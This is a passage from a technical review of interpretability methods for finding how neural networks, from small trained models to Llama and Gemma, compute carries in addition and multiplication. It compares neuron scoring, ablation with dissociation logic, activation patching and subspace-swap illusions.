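This is a reasonable conclusion about the neurons in the sets, but the search could not have found neurons that respond only to carries, because the 1,000 selection questions contained none. A neuron that is active only when the units digits sum to ten or more would have been inactive on every selection question, so its activation would not have varied with the digits and it could not have passed any threshold. In the follow-up, it would have kept its value from 347 + 231, which means "no carry", and the answer would have been 572.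 We would therefore expect the same result whether the model handles carries through a quite separate mechanism or through neurons right next to the selected ones that the screening could not have found.

The selection questions included no pair of units digits that sums to ten or more, so they left out some digit sums as well as carries. The swap still changed the units digit to 2, the last digit of 7 + 5, so neurons chosen only on sums below ten must also help with larger ones.

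A screen for carry neurons would need different questions. One could keep the tens digits fixed, as in 347 + 231 and 347 + 235, and group the questions by whether the units digits carry into the tens. Repeating this for many pairs of tens digits, and scoring each neuron within each pair, would prevent the tens digits from contributing to the score. The units digits would still differ between the groups, because they determine the carry.

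### How the threshold decides the size of the set

A threshold of 0.5 selects 60% of a layer, which may suggest that the score discriminates poorly between neurons. The Fisher score F is a neuron's variation between classes divided by its variation within them, so the classes account for F/(1 + F) of its total variation. This share is at least one third for neurons that pass a threshold of 0.5, and at least 47% for those that pass 0.9.

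Chance cannot produce scores like these. Sums without a carry allow 55 pairs of units digits, and for 1,000 questions in 55 classes, a neuron whose activation is pure noise has an expected score of about 54/945, or 0.06. Most neurons in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B therefore do respond to the digits. But Baeumel and colleagues describe scores between 0.1 and 1.0 as weak to moderate discrimination, and every threshold they tried lies in that range, so a neuron can enter the tens set even when the tens digits explain only a third of its behaviour.

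*Arithmetic in the Wild* found a far smaller set of addition neurons in a closely related model, scoring neurons by their output weights rather than their activations. The study first found the part of the residual stream that determines the sum, by learning which directions have to change for the model to give another question's answer. A neuron's score is the length of its output weights within those directions divided by their full length, so a neuron that writes only to this part of the stream scores 1. With a threshold of 0.4, only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 qualified, and setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

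The 0.2% and 60% figures measure different things, because the two studies address different questions and cover different numbers of layers. Still, the contrast suggests that many neurons respond to the digits and only a few write the answer. The choice of threshold also affects the smaller set. When the other neurons in the layer are set to zero, the remaining errors are mostly on sums of two large numbers, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* takes this as a sign that the threshold excluded some neurons that handle size.

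Large sets are also harder to test against random sets of the same size. Suppose that 30 of Kruthoff's 128 neurons did all the carrying. A random set of 86 would contain 20 of them on average, and ablating it might well stop most carries. When the selected set is 28 of 14,336 neurons, a random set of the same size would almost never contain any of them.

One random set is not enough for comparison. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) ablated neurons chosen for each of 16 constructs and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size. A few random sets happened to include neurons the model depended on heavily, and the spread in damage kept growing as more sets were drawn. At the end of training, the chosen neurons did more damage than all 320 random sets for only 8 of the 16 constructs.

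### Scoring by influence on the answer

Since a neuron can respond to carries without affecting the answer, several studies from 2026 rank neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the answer on a given question. In its simplest form the score is

activation × ∂M/∂activation

where M is a measure of the output, such as the log probability of the model's answer. The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which M changes when the activation changes slightly. The product is a rough estimate of how much M would fall if the activation went to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1.5 scores 0.75. Ranking by activation would reverse their order. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons at once.

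The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line between the neuron's actual value and zero, which may be badly wrong in a deep network. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over several points between those values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, preferred relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the current question. On a grammar task, RelP found smaller sets of neurons that could reproduce the model's behaviour, and it needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

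Arora and colleagues then combined attribution with input classes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and used the last digit of the answer as the class. For each neuron, they calculated the AUROC of its attribution scores instead of its activations. For each of the ten digits, they found neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best neuron for answers ending in 1 reached 0.999.

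They also ran the search with classes that should not matter. Adding in base 10 does not obviously require the remainder after division by 3 or 7, and the AUROCs for such remainders stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This check takes little extra work and shows how high the scores get when there is nothing to find. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and may follow the approximate size of the sum instead of the digit. They do not list carries among their classes, although 4,500 of the 10,000 questions have a carry from the units.

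Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of score directly. On a million pieces of ordinary text, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and looked for groups that kept appearing together. A group explained a new piece of text if removing it changed the model's prediction and keeping it, while removing nearly everything else in the same layers, preserved the prediction. These are the shares of text that the groups explained:

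| Score | Text explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient only | 6.31% |
| Activation only (three versions) | 2.53% to 2.74% |
| Groups with neurons shuffled between them | 2.91% |

Shilov and colleagues found that ranking neurons by activation alone, on one piece of text, did no better than shuffling. This does not refute Kruthoff's method or the Fisher score, which rank neurons by how their activity differs between classes. A neuron that is always highly active would rank high in the first ranking but low in the other two.

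Attribution's top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons of *Arithmetic in the Wild*. A random 40 would include about 0.08 on average, so the two methods clearly detect something in common. But attribution missed the other 11 and ranked 23 neurons from outside the set above them.

Two attribution methods can disagree by at least as much. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons on each of 1,000 questions, for addition and five other tasks, and kept those that appeared in at least half the questions of a task. They did this with both a form of integrated gradients and RelP. Of the neurons kept by either method, on average only 16% were kept by both. For addition, removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, so the selection did find neurons that matter.

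But few neurons recurred from question to question. Across tasks and models, a median of about 4% of a question's top neurons also belonged to the task's common set. An average score over a whole class of questions can hide this, because a neuron that is decisive for a tenth of the carry questions and irrelevant to the rest may get the same average as one that contributes a little to all of them.

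## Removing a component and seeing which questions fail

A high score only suggests that a component is worth testing. Researchers usually then remove the component, run the network on every class of input, and record which classes fail and which digits of the answer are wrong. If only the carry questions fail, they conclude that the component is involved in carrying.

It helps to work out the expected errors in advance. Suppose a network really does use the schoolbook method. One of its components makes the carry out of the tens column, and another does the base addition in that column. Removing them should have these effects, where "?" stands for a wrong digit:

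| Component removed | 234 + 512 | 234 + 581 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 746 | 815 |
| Makes the carry out of the tens | 746 | 715 |
| Base addition in the tens | 7?6 | 8?5 |

If we only count wrong answers, removing the carry component breaks just the question with a carry, while removing the base addition component breaks both questions, because a carry question also needs base addition. Checking which digits are wrong tells us more. On 234 + 581, removing the carry component makes the hundreds digit wrong but leaves the tens digit correct. Removing the base addition component makes the tens digit wrong but leaves the hundreds digit correct.

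### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long reasoned this way about brain injuries. In a single dissociation, damage to one part harms one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, damage to a second part has the reverse effect. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example: patients with lesions in Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with lesions in Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. For addition, a double dissociation would mean that removing component A breaks carrying but not base addition, and removing component B breaks base addition but not carrying.

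A single dissociation may show only that one class of questions is harder. Suppose the network's score for the correct digit beats the runner-up by 5 points on questions without a carry, but by only 1 point on questions with one. If removing a component lowers the correct digit's score by 2 points, the network will fail every carry question and no others, even if the component only helps it read digits. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* describes the same problem in experiments that disrupt brain areas with magnetic pulses, where one task may be less sensitive than the other or the process behind it may be harder to measure.

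A double dissociation excludes this explanation. If each removal only did general damage, and more damage never improved performance on any class, the network could not do worse on one class and better on the other after the more damaging removal. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves more generally that two measures showing a double dissociation cannot both depend on the same single quantity. The proof assumes that both measures move in the same direction as that quantity changes, but ablation can violate this assumption.

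Even a genuine double dissociation does not show that A and B are separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which double dissociations arose in artificial neural networks without clearly separable parts. A and B may be parts of the same mechanism and differ only in how much each step relies on them.

The size of the errors can make a single dissociation more convincing. In Kruthoff's neuron ablation, for example, every wrong digit was missing only the carried 1.

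### One layer, three heads, five digits

For carries, this line of work starts with the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez. A five-digit question and its answer take up 18 tokens, numbered 0 to 17, with the "=" at position 11. They gave the model three attention heads because that number produced the clearest attention patterns. With two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits, and with four, two of the heads attended to the same pairs and seemed to share a task. The neat match between heads and subtasks is therefore partly a result of choosing a model with three heads.

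They first ablated one token position at a time and measured the loss, which is the average of −log p over the answer digits, where p is the probability the model gives the correct digit. Removing position 17 or any position from 0 to 10 left the loss at about 0.07. Removing a position from 11 to 16 raised it to between 0.32 and 1.18. (The main text calls this mean ablation, but the appendix says that the replacement value was zero.)

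On the hand-written questions and the 64 random ones, removing each of these six positions mainly affected one answer digit. Removing position 12, for instance, made only the second digit wrong in 97 questions, and the next most common error pattern occurred in 7. Quirke and Barez conclude that the model computes one answer digit per step, just before it writes that digit.

The conclusion is correct, but the model's design more or less guarantees it. In a one-layer transformer, the output of the heads and the MLP at a position is used only to predict the next token, because there is no later layer to carry it to other positions. Removing the output at position 12 can therefore directly affect only the second answer digit. The few errors in other digits probably come from questions that the intact model already gets wrong, or from wrong digits that become part of the input as the model generates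 the rest of the answer.

The model also could not have worked out the carries early and saved them for later, because the heads in its only layer can read the digits at earlier positions but not anything computed there. Quirke and Barez instead call early calculation feasible and suggest that training favours a more compact algorithm.

Removing heads is more informative, because nothing in the design determines which head does what. The main text and the appendix give different figures for the loss on questions that need only base addition:

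| Source | Loss after removing each head in turn |
|---|---|
| Main text, heads called 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 0.08, 0.08, 3.7 |
| Appendix, heads numbered 0, 1 and 2 | 0.016, 4.712, 0.062 |

The main text and the appendix give the important head different positions, third in one and middle in the other. The main text may order the heads by the column they attend to, which would explain the different positions but not the different losses. One of the appendix losses, 0.016, is even lower than the 0.05 the main text gives for the intact model, so the two sets of losses may come from different runs or different questions. Both sets show that base addition depends heavily on one head and hardly at all on the other two.

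This is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require removing each of the other two heads to show that the carry questions fail, then removing the base-add head to show that carries still reach the next column. Quirke and Barez instead infer what these heads do from the columns they attend to and from a ranking of how much each removal raises the overall loss. Removing the head that attends two columns to the right has little effect. This fits their account, since that column changes the digit only if it carries and the column in between sums to nine, which happens in 4.5% of random questions. But the small effect could also mean that the head does very little.

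Quirke and Barez's main untested claim is that the MLP works as a lookup table with 60 entries. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a digit of the answer depends only on the base sum and on whether a carry arrives, which makes 20 cases. A table with 20 entries would give the same answers, and so would an MLP that used no table. Quirke and Barez suggest an ablation study of the MLP. In a second one-layer model, they found that removing the MLP at a given position affects the digit predicted there, but this doesn't show how the MLP combines the heads' results.

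Other parts of the model also remain unexplained. At the "=", all three heads contribute to the second digit of the answer, although the proposed algorithm does not require this. Quirke and Barez say they have not worked out the details. In the second model, an automated search for each node's purpose left some nodes labelled "??".

### Automating the search

Quirke and colleagues extended this search to 46 models with one to four layers, which handled numbers of 5 to 15 digits. They describe each subtask as a list of properties, and a program looks for nodes that have them all. For example, to count as doing base addition in the hundreds column, a node has to attend to both hundreds digits. It must sit at a position where the model has already read those digits but has not yet written the hundreds digit of the answer. Ablating the node must also make that answer digit wrong, even on questions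 without a carry.

The search also uses the order of the steps. A node that combines the three-way labels of several columns has to come after the nodes that produce those labels. To get the first answer digit right, the model needs every column's label by the last token before that digit.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, a head counts as attending to a digit if it gives that digit more than 1% of its attention, and many heads could do that without using the digit. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation test.

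Recording which answer digits go wrong is also more useful here than in the one-layer model, because second-layer heads can read what the first layer wrote at earlier positions. In one five-digit model, removing a single first-layer head at position 10 affected the first four digits of the answer but not the last two. After the "=", all the nodes at a given position affected only one answer digit. This was not guaranteed for first-layer nodes, since the second layer could have used their results at other positions.

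Of the 29 models with fewer than ten errors per million questions, 13 only add, 14 add and subtract, and two only subtract. The claim that the accurate models share an algorithm for addition applies to the 27 that can add. Quirke and colleagues found the same set of subtasks, in a workable order, in all of them.

A search for named subtasks can find only those subtasks. Any network that adds correctly must handle both digits and carries, so a program that looks for nodes whose removal disrupts one or the other will probably find some. If a node does something that isn't on the list of subtasks, the program either leaves it unlabelled or gives it the label of the closest subtask.

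Quirke and colleagues reply that they derived the algorithm from the models and did not impose it on them. Their records partly support this. They rejected two earlier hypotheses, the first of which used base add, make carry and sum nine but not the three-way label. They built the third hypothesis step by step from experimental results, including the finding about the head at position 10.

Quirke and colleagues derived the algorithm from a five-digit model, and they already had the list of subtasks when they began searching the other models. Even in the five-digit model, the outputs of two heads could have either two or three states, and they say that slightly different versions of the algorithm would fit equally well. They also had no tool for examining the MLP's output as they had examined the heads', so where a head and the MLP at the same position are both necessary, they credit the calculation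 to both. They ran the algorithm as a Python program on a million additions without an error, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the network uses it.

Another of their tests answers the worry better. They keep only the nodes that the search identified and disrupt all the others. The models they tested this way remained accurate at addition, so the map includes everything essential to it. For subtraction, the map was missing some heads. The test still doesn't show that the names are right. One could check the names by also searching for subtasks that addition does not need, as Arora and colleagues did with remainders, and seeing how often the program finds them.

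### What to put in the component's place

All of these results depend on the value that replaces the component. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every question. It cannot carry any information about the digits, but later layers were trained with that constant present. Setting it to zero may therefore break many answers, and the carry questions will fail first if they have the smallest margins. Mean ablation would leave the activation at 5 and change nothing. Errors under zero ablation therefore don't show that the network uses the neuron to compute anything.

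*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. One comes from losing the component's information. The other, which the paper calls spoofing, comes from giving later components a value that conflicts with their other inputs. The paper proposes reducing spoofing by replacing the component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. No constant contains information about the question, so any extra loss from a different constant must be due to spoofing.

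The base-add head of Quirke and Barez seems to be an example of this. A model without the digit sums could assign each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3. After mean ablation the loss was 3.7, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong digits. The head clearly matters, but the size of the increase partly reflects the average output's effect on the MLP.

The replacement value can also determine which class fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places all replacement values on a common scale. Take two matched questions, one with a carry and one without. If a is the neuron's normal activation on the current question, m is the midpoint between its activations on the two questions, and v is the replacement value, its position on the scale is

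λ = (v − m) / (a − m).

The neuron keeps its original value at λ = 1, takes the value it would have on the other question at λ = −1, and has a value that favours neither question at λ = 0.

A hypothetical neuron has activation 3 on carry questions and 1 on the others, so m = 2. On a carry question, zero ablation gives λ = (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2, a stronger "no carry" signal than any question without a carry produces. The carry questions may fail, but the others won't, because zero only strengthens their "no carry" signal. If a second neuron has the opposite values, 1 on carry questions and 3 on the others, setting it to zero signals a carry. The network may then add a 1 where none is due, so only the questions without a carry can fail.

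The two neurons produce a double dissociation between questions with and without a carry, although they hold the same information. The proof above does not apply, because evidence for a carry helps one class and harms the other. This result also casts some doubt on Kruthoff's decision head, because the unwanted 1s that appeared without it may depend on where zero happens to lie for that head.

Mean ablation avoids the problem only if the average is taken over equal numbers of both kinds of question. The first neuron's average is then 2 and λ is 0. If 80% of the questions have a carry, the average is 2.6, which pushes the answer towards "carry", so the questions without a carry are now the ones that may fail. The same neuron can therefore appear to matter for either class, depending on the mix of questions.

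Even with resampling, the combination of values may be new to the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons normally stay within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur, but combining the first neuron's value from the first point with the second neuron's value from the second point gives (1, 1), outside the circle. They call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates pathways the network does not normally use.

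How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) checked whether successful interventions to change a language model's answer depended on later neurons taking values outside their normal range. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes did. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task when one particular method was used to search for an effective change. These interventions were not ablations, and the check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. Still, the low figures suggest that the problem is not universal.

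Whether zero and mean ablation agree depends largely on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared how much each method reduced accuracy on grammar tests. The correlation between the two sets of reductions was 0.988 to 0.999 for most of the models, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often are not. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced arithmetic accuracy by 60 percentage points with zero ablation and 55 with mean ablation, while general ability fell by 1 point in both cases. Removing five random heads had almost no effect on arithmetic. This is a well-controlled single dissociation between arithmetic and other abilities, but it does not separate carrying from base addition.

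Tests that keep a few components and replace all the others are much more sensitive to the choice of replacement. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the three standard replacements gave results within seven points of each other when the researchers removed one component at a time. When they kept only the selected components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero as the replacement and in 3% with resampling. Zero did better because it removed everything in the rest of the network that lowered the prediction's score, which is unrelated to the selected components. The correct token could even score higher than in the intact model.

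## Swapping activations between matched inputs

An ablation can make the network's answer wrong just by disrupting later layers. Activation patching is a stricter test because it succeeds only if the network gives a specific new answer, worked out in advance, which general damage rarely produces.

The base is the question the network is answering, and the source is the question that supplies the activation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for interpretability methods, pairs the base 17 + 75 = 92 with the source 11 + 71 = 82. Both answers end in 2, but only the base has a carry. If a patch changes only the carry, the tens column of the base becomes 1 + 7 + 0, and the network should answer 82.

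But the two questions differ in more than the carry:

| Quantity | 17 + 75 | 11 + 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Tens digits | 1 and 7 | 1 and 7 |
| Units digits | 7 and 5 | 1 and 1 |
| Units sum | 12 | 2 |
| Carry into the tens | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit of the answer | 2 | 2 |
| Tens digit of the answer | 9 | 8 |
| Whole answer | 92 | 82 |

A component that holds the units digits, the tens digit of the answer or the whole answer would also produce 82, because 82 is the source's own answer. Mueller and colleagues illustrate their method with a less tidy pair, the base 17 + 25 = 42 and the source 30 + 47 = 77, which separates these possibilities:

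| What the swapped component holds | Base 17 + 75, source 11 + 71 | Base 17 + 25, source 30 + 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 92 | 42 |
| The carry | 82 | 32 |
| The two units digits | 82 | 37 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 82 | 72 |
| The whole answer | 82 | 77 |

In the second pair, 32 is not the answer to either question, so the network has to combine the base's digits with the source's carry to produce it. The inputs in the first pair differ less, so a swap is less likely to disturb the network in unrelated ways, but a successful swap is much harder to interpret.

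### Toggling one carry in a cascade

A control swap helps to rule out the possibility that a swap changes the answer just by disturbing the network. Suppose the base is 445 + 555 = 1000 and we are studying how the network computes the hundreds digit, which depends on the carry from the units. If the source is 444 + 555 = 999, there is no carry from the units, so the hundreds digit should change to 9. If the source is instead 446 + 555 = 1001, a same-class control, the first number's units digit still changes by one but the carry remains, so the hundreds digit should stay 0. If the first swap affects only the position that writes the hundreds digit, the answer should become 1900. This is a good prediction to test because 1900 is not a plausible arithmetic slip.

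In the 2026 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues used tests of this kind to check whether their networks resolve carries across several columns. They tested four models. Two only add and two also subtract, and each pair has one model for six-digit numbers and one for eight-digit numbers. Swaps that toggled only the deciding carry changed exactly the affected answer digit, and same-class control swaps did not. This is stronger evidence than their ablations because the control swaps also inserted activity from a different question.

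They also used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. The running carry came from nodes at the last few tokens of the question, not from the "=" token, although information about the carry passes through there. Several heads deliver the carry to the position that writes the answer digit, and no single head is necessary.

At that position, an MLP in the last layer combines the carry with the column's own digits. To test how it does this, Quirke and colleagues gradually moved its carry input from the "no carry" value to the "carry" value. The output behaved as a step function, staying near one result and then switching to the other, as expected if the carry is a yes-or-no quantity. This evidence is strongest if the scores behind the digits also jump, because the chosen digit has to switch at some point even if the scores change smoothly. Quirke and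 colleagues repeated the test on models that add numbers of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, and on the mixed models.

Patching can also show which of two copies of a value the network uses. In a five-digit model, one head determines whether a carry reaches the hundreds column. An earlier position already holds the right value, but the head calculates the carry again from the tens digits and uses the earlier value only when the two disagree. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network learned the simple calculation from the tens digits first and the correction later in training.

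These results match the order of steps in the published algorithm, but not its timing. The algorithm resolves every carry by the "=" token, but in the models the resolved carry becomes readable only when the network is about to write the answer. The delay is two tokens in models for five- and six-digit numbers and three tokens in models for eight-digit numbers.

Quirke and colleagues report no flip rates for the addition carry, so readers can't tell whether the swaps worked almost always or only usually. They do report rates for borrowing in the six-digit mixed model, where swapping a group of last-layer heads flipped the answer digit every time and the matched control never did. They rate their confidence in the patching results as medium to medium-high, and they have not shown that any single head selects the deciding column. In models for longer numbers, the activations with and without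 a carry lie close together, which makes it hard to trace where the running carry comes from. For the other accurate models, the evidence is still the automated search and the ablations.

### Carries in a multiplication network

Multiplication is a harder test because its carries can take many values. Satariyan and colleagues trained their model to write a space before each digit, and the model predicts the digit from the activity at that space. Their best model with these spaces got 89% of four-digit multiplications right, compared with 1% for a model without them.

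Each answer digit is the last digit of S + c, where S is the sum of the digit products in that column and c is the incoming carry. If the base input has S = 23 and c = 10, the total is 33 and the digit is 3. A source input with S = 23 and c = 5 has a total of 28, so moving its carry into the base should change the digit to 8. S was identical in at least 90% of the pairs that Satariyan and colleagues used.

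Matching greatly raised the score. Inserting the average state of all the source questions produced the predicted digit about 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Inserting states from individually matched sources produced it 85% to 95% of the time. But this difference is weak evidence of where the network keeps the carry, because the patch covered every layer, including the last. After the last layer, the state at the space fully determines the next digit, so the patch has to copy the source's answer. Matching on S makes that answer the same as the predicted one, as with 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

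Patches at earlier layers are more informative because later layers can still read the rest of the question and overwrite the inserted value. For the thousands digit, the success rate was 46% after the third of the six layers, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. After the fifth layer, nearly all the relevant information was at the space before that digit, and patching any other position had almost no effect.

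They also varied the difference between the two carries. If the base's carry is larger by Δ, the digit should go down by Δ, wrapping from 0 to 9. The thousands digit moved by the right amount in 95% to 100% of cases for every difference tested. A difference of 10 can't test this, because the digit should then stay the same.

A swap that fails at one position may succeed at another. For the ten-thousands digit, patching the space before it had no effect until after the fifth layer, and even then worked only 15% of the time. In the third and fourth layers, patching the space before the digit to its left worked 36% to 39% of the time. The model writes that digit first and needs the same carry to compute it. A researcher who had tested only the space before the ten-thousands digit would have concluded that the network barely used this carry.

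Satariyan and colleagues point out that sources whose S has a different last digit would show whether the inserted state holds the carry or the total S + c. If the source had S = 27 and c = 5, moving the carry would still give 8, but moving the total of 32 would give 2. The ring of carry values already gives some correlational evidence for the carry. For the thousands digit, the states are still in order of carry after the fourth layer and group by answer digit only after the last layer.

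### A carry that language models may not have

The networks above learned only arithmetic, but Mueller and colleagues looked for a carry in two general language models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They hypothesized that the models add two-digit numbers by the schoolbook method and hold the carry as a separate variable. They searched the residual stream at two places, the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt, and used only questions that the model answered correctly.

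Half of their pairs are random. The other half are like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The main text describes these as pairs that do not change the carry, which is wrong, because 7 + 5 carries and 1 + 1 does not. The main text also notes that these pairs always require a new answer, which would be impossible if the carry stayed the same. The appendix has it right: the source adds a carry where the base has none and removes one where the base has it. (The main text also defines a carry as a units sum greater than 10, which would leave out 5 + 5. Again, the appendix gives the correct rule.)

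The benchmark compares several ways of choosing what to swap. The crudest swaps the whole residual stream at one token. Masking learns which coordinates of the stream to swap. The coordinates can be the stream's own entries, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe each activation with a few active features. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead learns new directions. If h_base and h_source are the two residual streams and the columns of W are the learned directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the patched stream is

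h_base + W Wᵀ (h_source − h_base).

The swap replaces only the part of the stream that lies along the learned directions. Training adjusts W so that the swap produces the predicted answers as often as possible. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry.

The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

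| What the patch swaps | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected coordinates | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Directions learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

Two trivial strategies give baselines for these scores. Leaving the model alone would succeed on about half of the random pairs, because two random questions have the same carry about half the time and the answer should then stay the same. It would fail on all the matched pairs, so it would score 25% overall. Copying the source's whole answer would succeed on the matched pairs and almost never on the random ones, so it would score about 50%. Most of the Gemma averages are only a little above 25%, and the best Llama result is 15 points above 50%.

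Mueller and colleagues call the Gemma results chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. On the matched pairs, patching seemed to locate the carry at the last token in Llama's middle layers, but they think it probably found the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in these pairs. On the random pairs, where the two don't always change together, they report a total failure. They warn that the models may contain no carry variable. This would fit the swaps by Baeumel and colleagues in a related Llama model, which transferred digits but mostly not the carry, and the evidence that Llama models add with neurons that respond periodically to numbers.

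Other possible explanations are that the carry is at a token outside the search, or in a form that swapping along straight directions cannot isolate. The Gemma result is also weak evidence about addition in general, because Gemma gets only 65% of the sums right, compared with 96% for Llama.

A 2025 shared task invited other researchers to beat these scores. One team entered the part on such variables, with two extensions of DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The only one it submitted for the carry passes the learned features through a nonlinear function. This method scored 53% on Llama, or 65% at the best layer, which is no better than DAS. It did raise the scores for isolating a city's continent, country and language in Llama, from 75%, 58% and 63% to 84%, 70% and 72%. Since the method clearly improves on DAS for those variables but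 not for the carry, it is a little more likely that the problem lies with the hypothesis.

### Pairs that should change nothing

A single score over all test pairs can make a patch that does nothing look as if it moves the carry. If 90% of the pairs have the same carry in base and source, a patch with no effect scores 90%. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) therefore scores pairs in which the source changes the carry separately from pairs in which it doesn't, and weights the two sets equally, so that a patch with no effect scores 50%.

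Their network adds 4-bit binary numbers. It is recurrent, meaning it reads one column at a time, starting from the units, and keeps a running state of 16 numbers. It gets all 256 possible sums right. Because only the state passes from one column to the next, it must contain all the information about the carry that the network needs. The network is therefore a useful check on the method, since a search that found no carry here would have to be faulty.

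Suppose the base is 3 + 1 = 4, or 0011 + 0001 = 0100 in binary. Its units column is 1 + 1, which carries. If the source is 2 + 1, the source's units column is 0 + 1, so there is no carry. Copying only the carry from this source into the base should change the answer to 0010, or 2. If the source is 7 + 1, the carry out of the units column is the same as in the base, so the answer should remain 4.

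To pass the test, a patch has to replace the carry without replacing the digit stored with it. Swapping the entire state after the units column replaces both, and the network reads the last digit of the answer from that state. With 2 + 1 as the source, the result would be 0011, or 3, instead of 2.

PLOT first records, over many pairs, how swapping activations at each candidate place changes the output, and how changing each carry in the schoolbook method would change the output. It then matches the two sets of effects using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the smallest total mismatch. It tunes the best matches on one set of pairs and tests them on another. This avoids training a separate set of directions for every place in the network.

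When Chang and colleagues restricted the search to the state's own 16 entries, the swaps scored 76.7%, about halfway between doing nothing and a perfect score. Choosing the column first and then searching within its state raised this to 79.2%. With principal components instead of single entries, these two methods scored 90.0% and 93.6%. DAS reached 99.1%, both when PLOT chose the column and when DAS searched all of them.

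In one training run, the best principal-component patches used only one or two directions per carry, while the equivalent patches on individual state entries used 8 or all 16 entries. So this network has something like a carry variable, but it spreads each carry over many entries of the state. Swapping entries one at a time would have represented this variable poorly.

### Swapping along a direction

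Swapping a combination of neurons therefore has real advantages, but it can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens. Here is a small invented layer with the structure they have in mind. Its output is the weighted sum of three neurons, and an output of 1 makes the network add a carry:

| Neuron | Activation with a carry | Activation without a carry | Outgoing weight |
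|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network uses only neuron C to handle carries. Neuron A responds to carries but has no effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. Neuron B could affect the output but is never active, and they call its direction dormant.

Suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that combines A and B equally. The base has no carry, so its activations are (0, 0, 0), and the source has one, so its activations are (1, 0, 1). They differ by 1/√2 along v. Adding that amount of v to the base gives (½, ½, 0), and the output becomes 2 × ½ = 1. The network adds a carry, as predicted, even though C is still 0. The patch used the difference in A to switch on B, which the network never does by itself. Swapping A alone or B alone would not have changed the output.

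Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, a small language model, on a task that requires choosing between two names. Swapping activity along a direction in one MLP layer strongly affected the choice, while swapping the whole layer had little effect. They expect this to be common in MLP layers, because these have many more neurons than the residual stream has entries. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer and 768 entries in the stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activity have no effect on the rest of the network. Training that rewards only the right answers could easily combine one of these with a dormant direction.

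In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such combinations exist but dispute that they are illusions. They argue that when a wide layer feeds a narrower one, some directions in the wide layer inevitably have no effect on the narrower one, and that a sensible explanation can fit the definition of an illusion. They also attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

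A second invented layer shows how the definition of an illusion could cover a sensible explanation. Neurons P and Q both have activation 1 on questions with a carry and 0 on questions without. P has outgoing weight 1 and Q has outgoing weight −1, so they cancel on every question. Copying only P's activation from a question with a carry into one without makes the output 1, so it seems fair to say that P pushes towards a carry. P's direction, (1, 0), is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). The first part varies with the carry but has no effect on the output. The second part does affect the output, but it never varies across questions because P and Q are always equal. P therefore meets the definition of an illusion, even though it is a single neuron with a clear effect.

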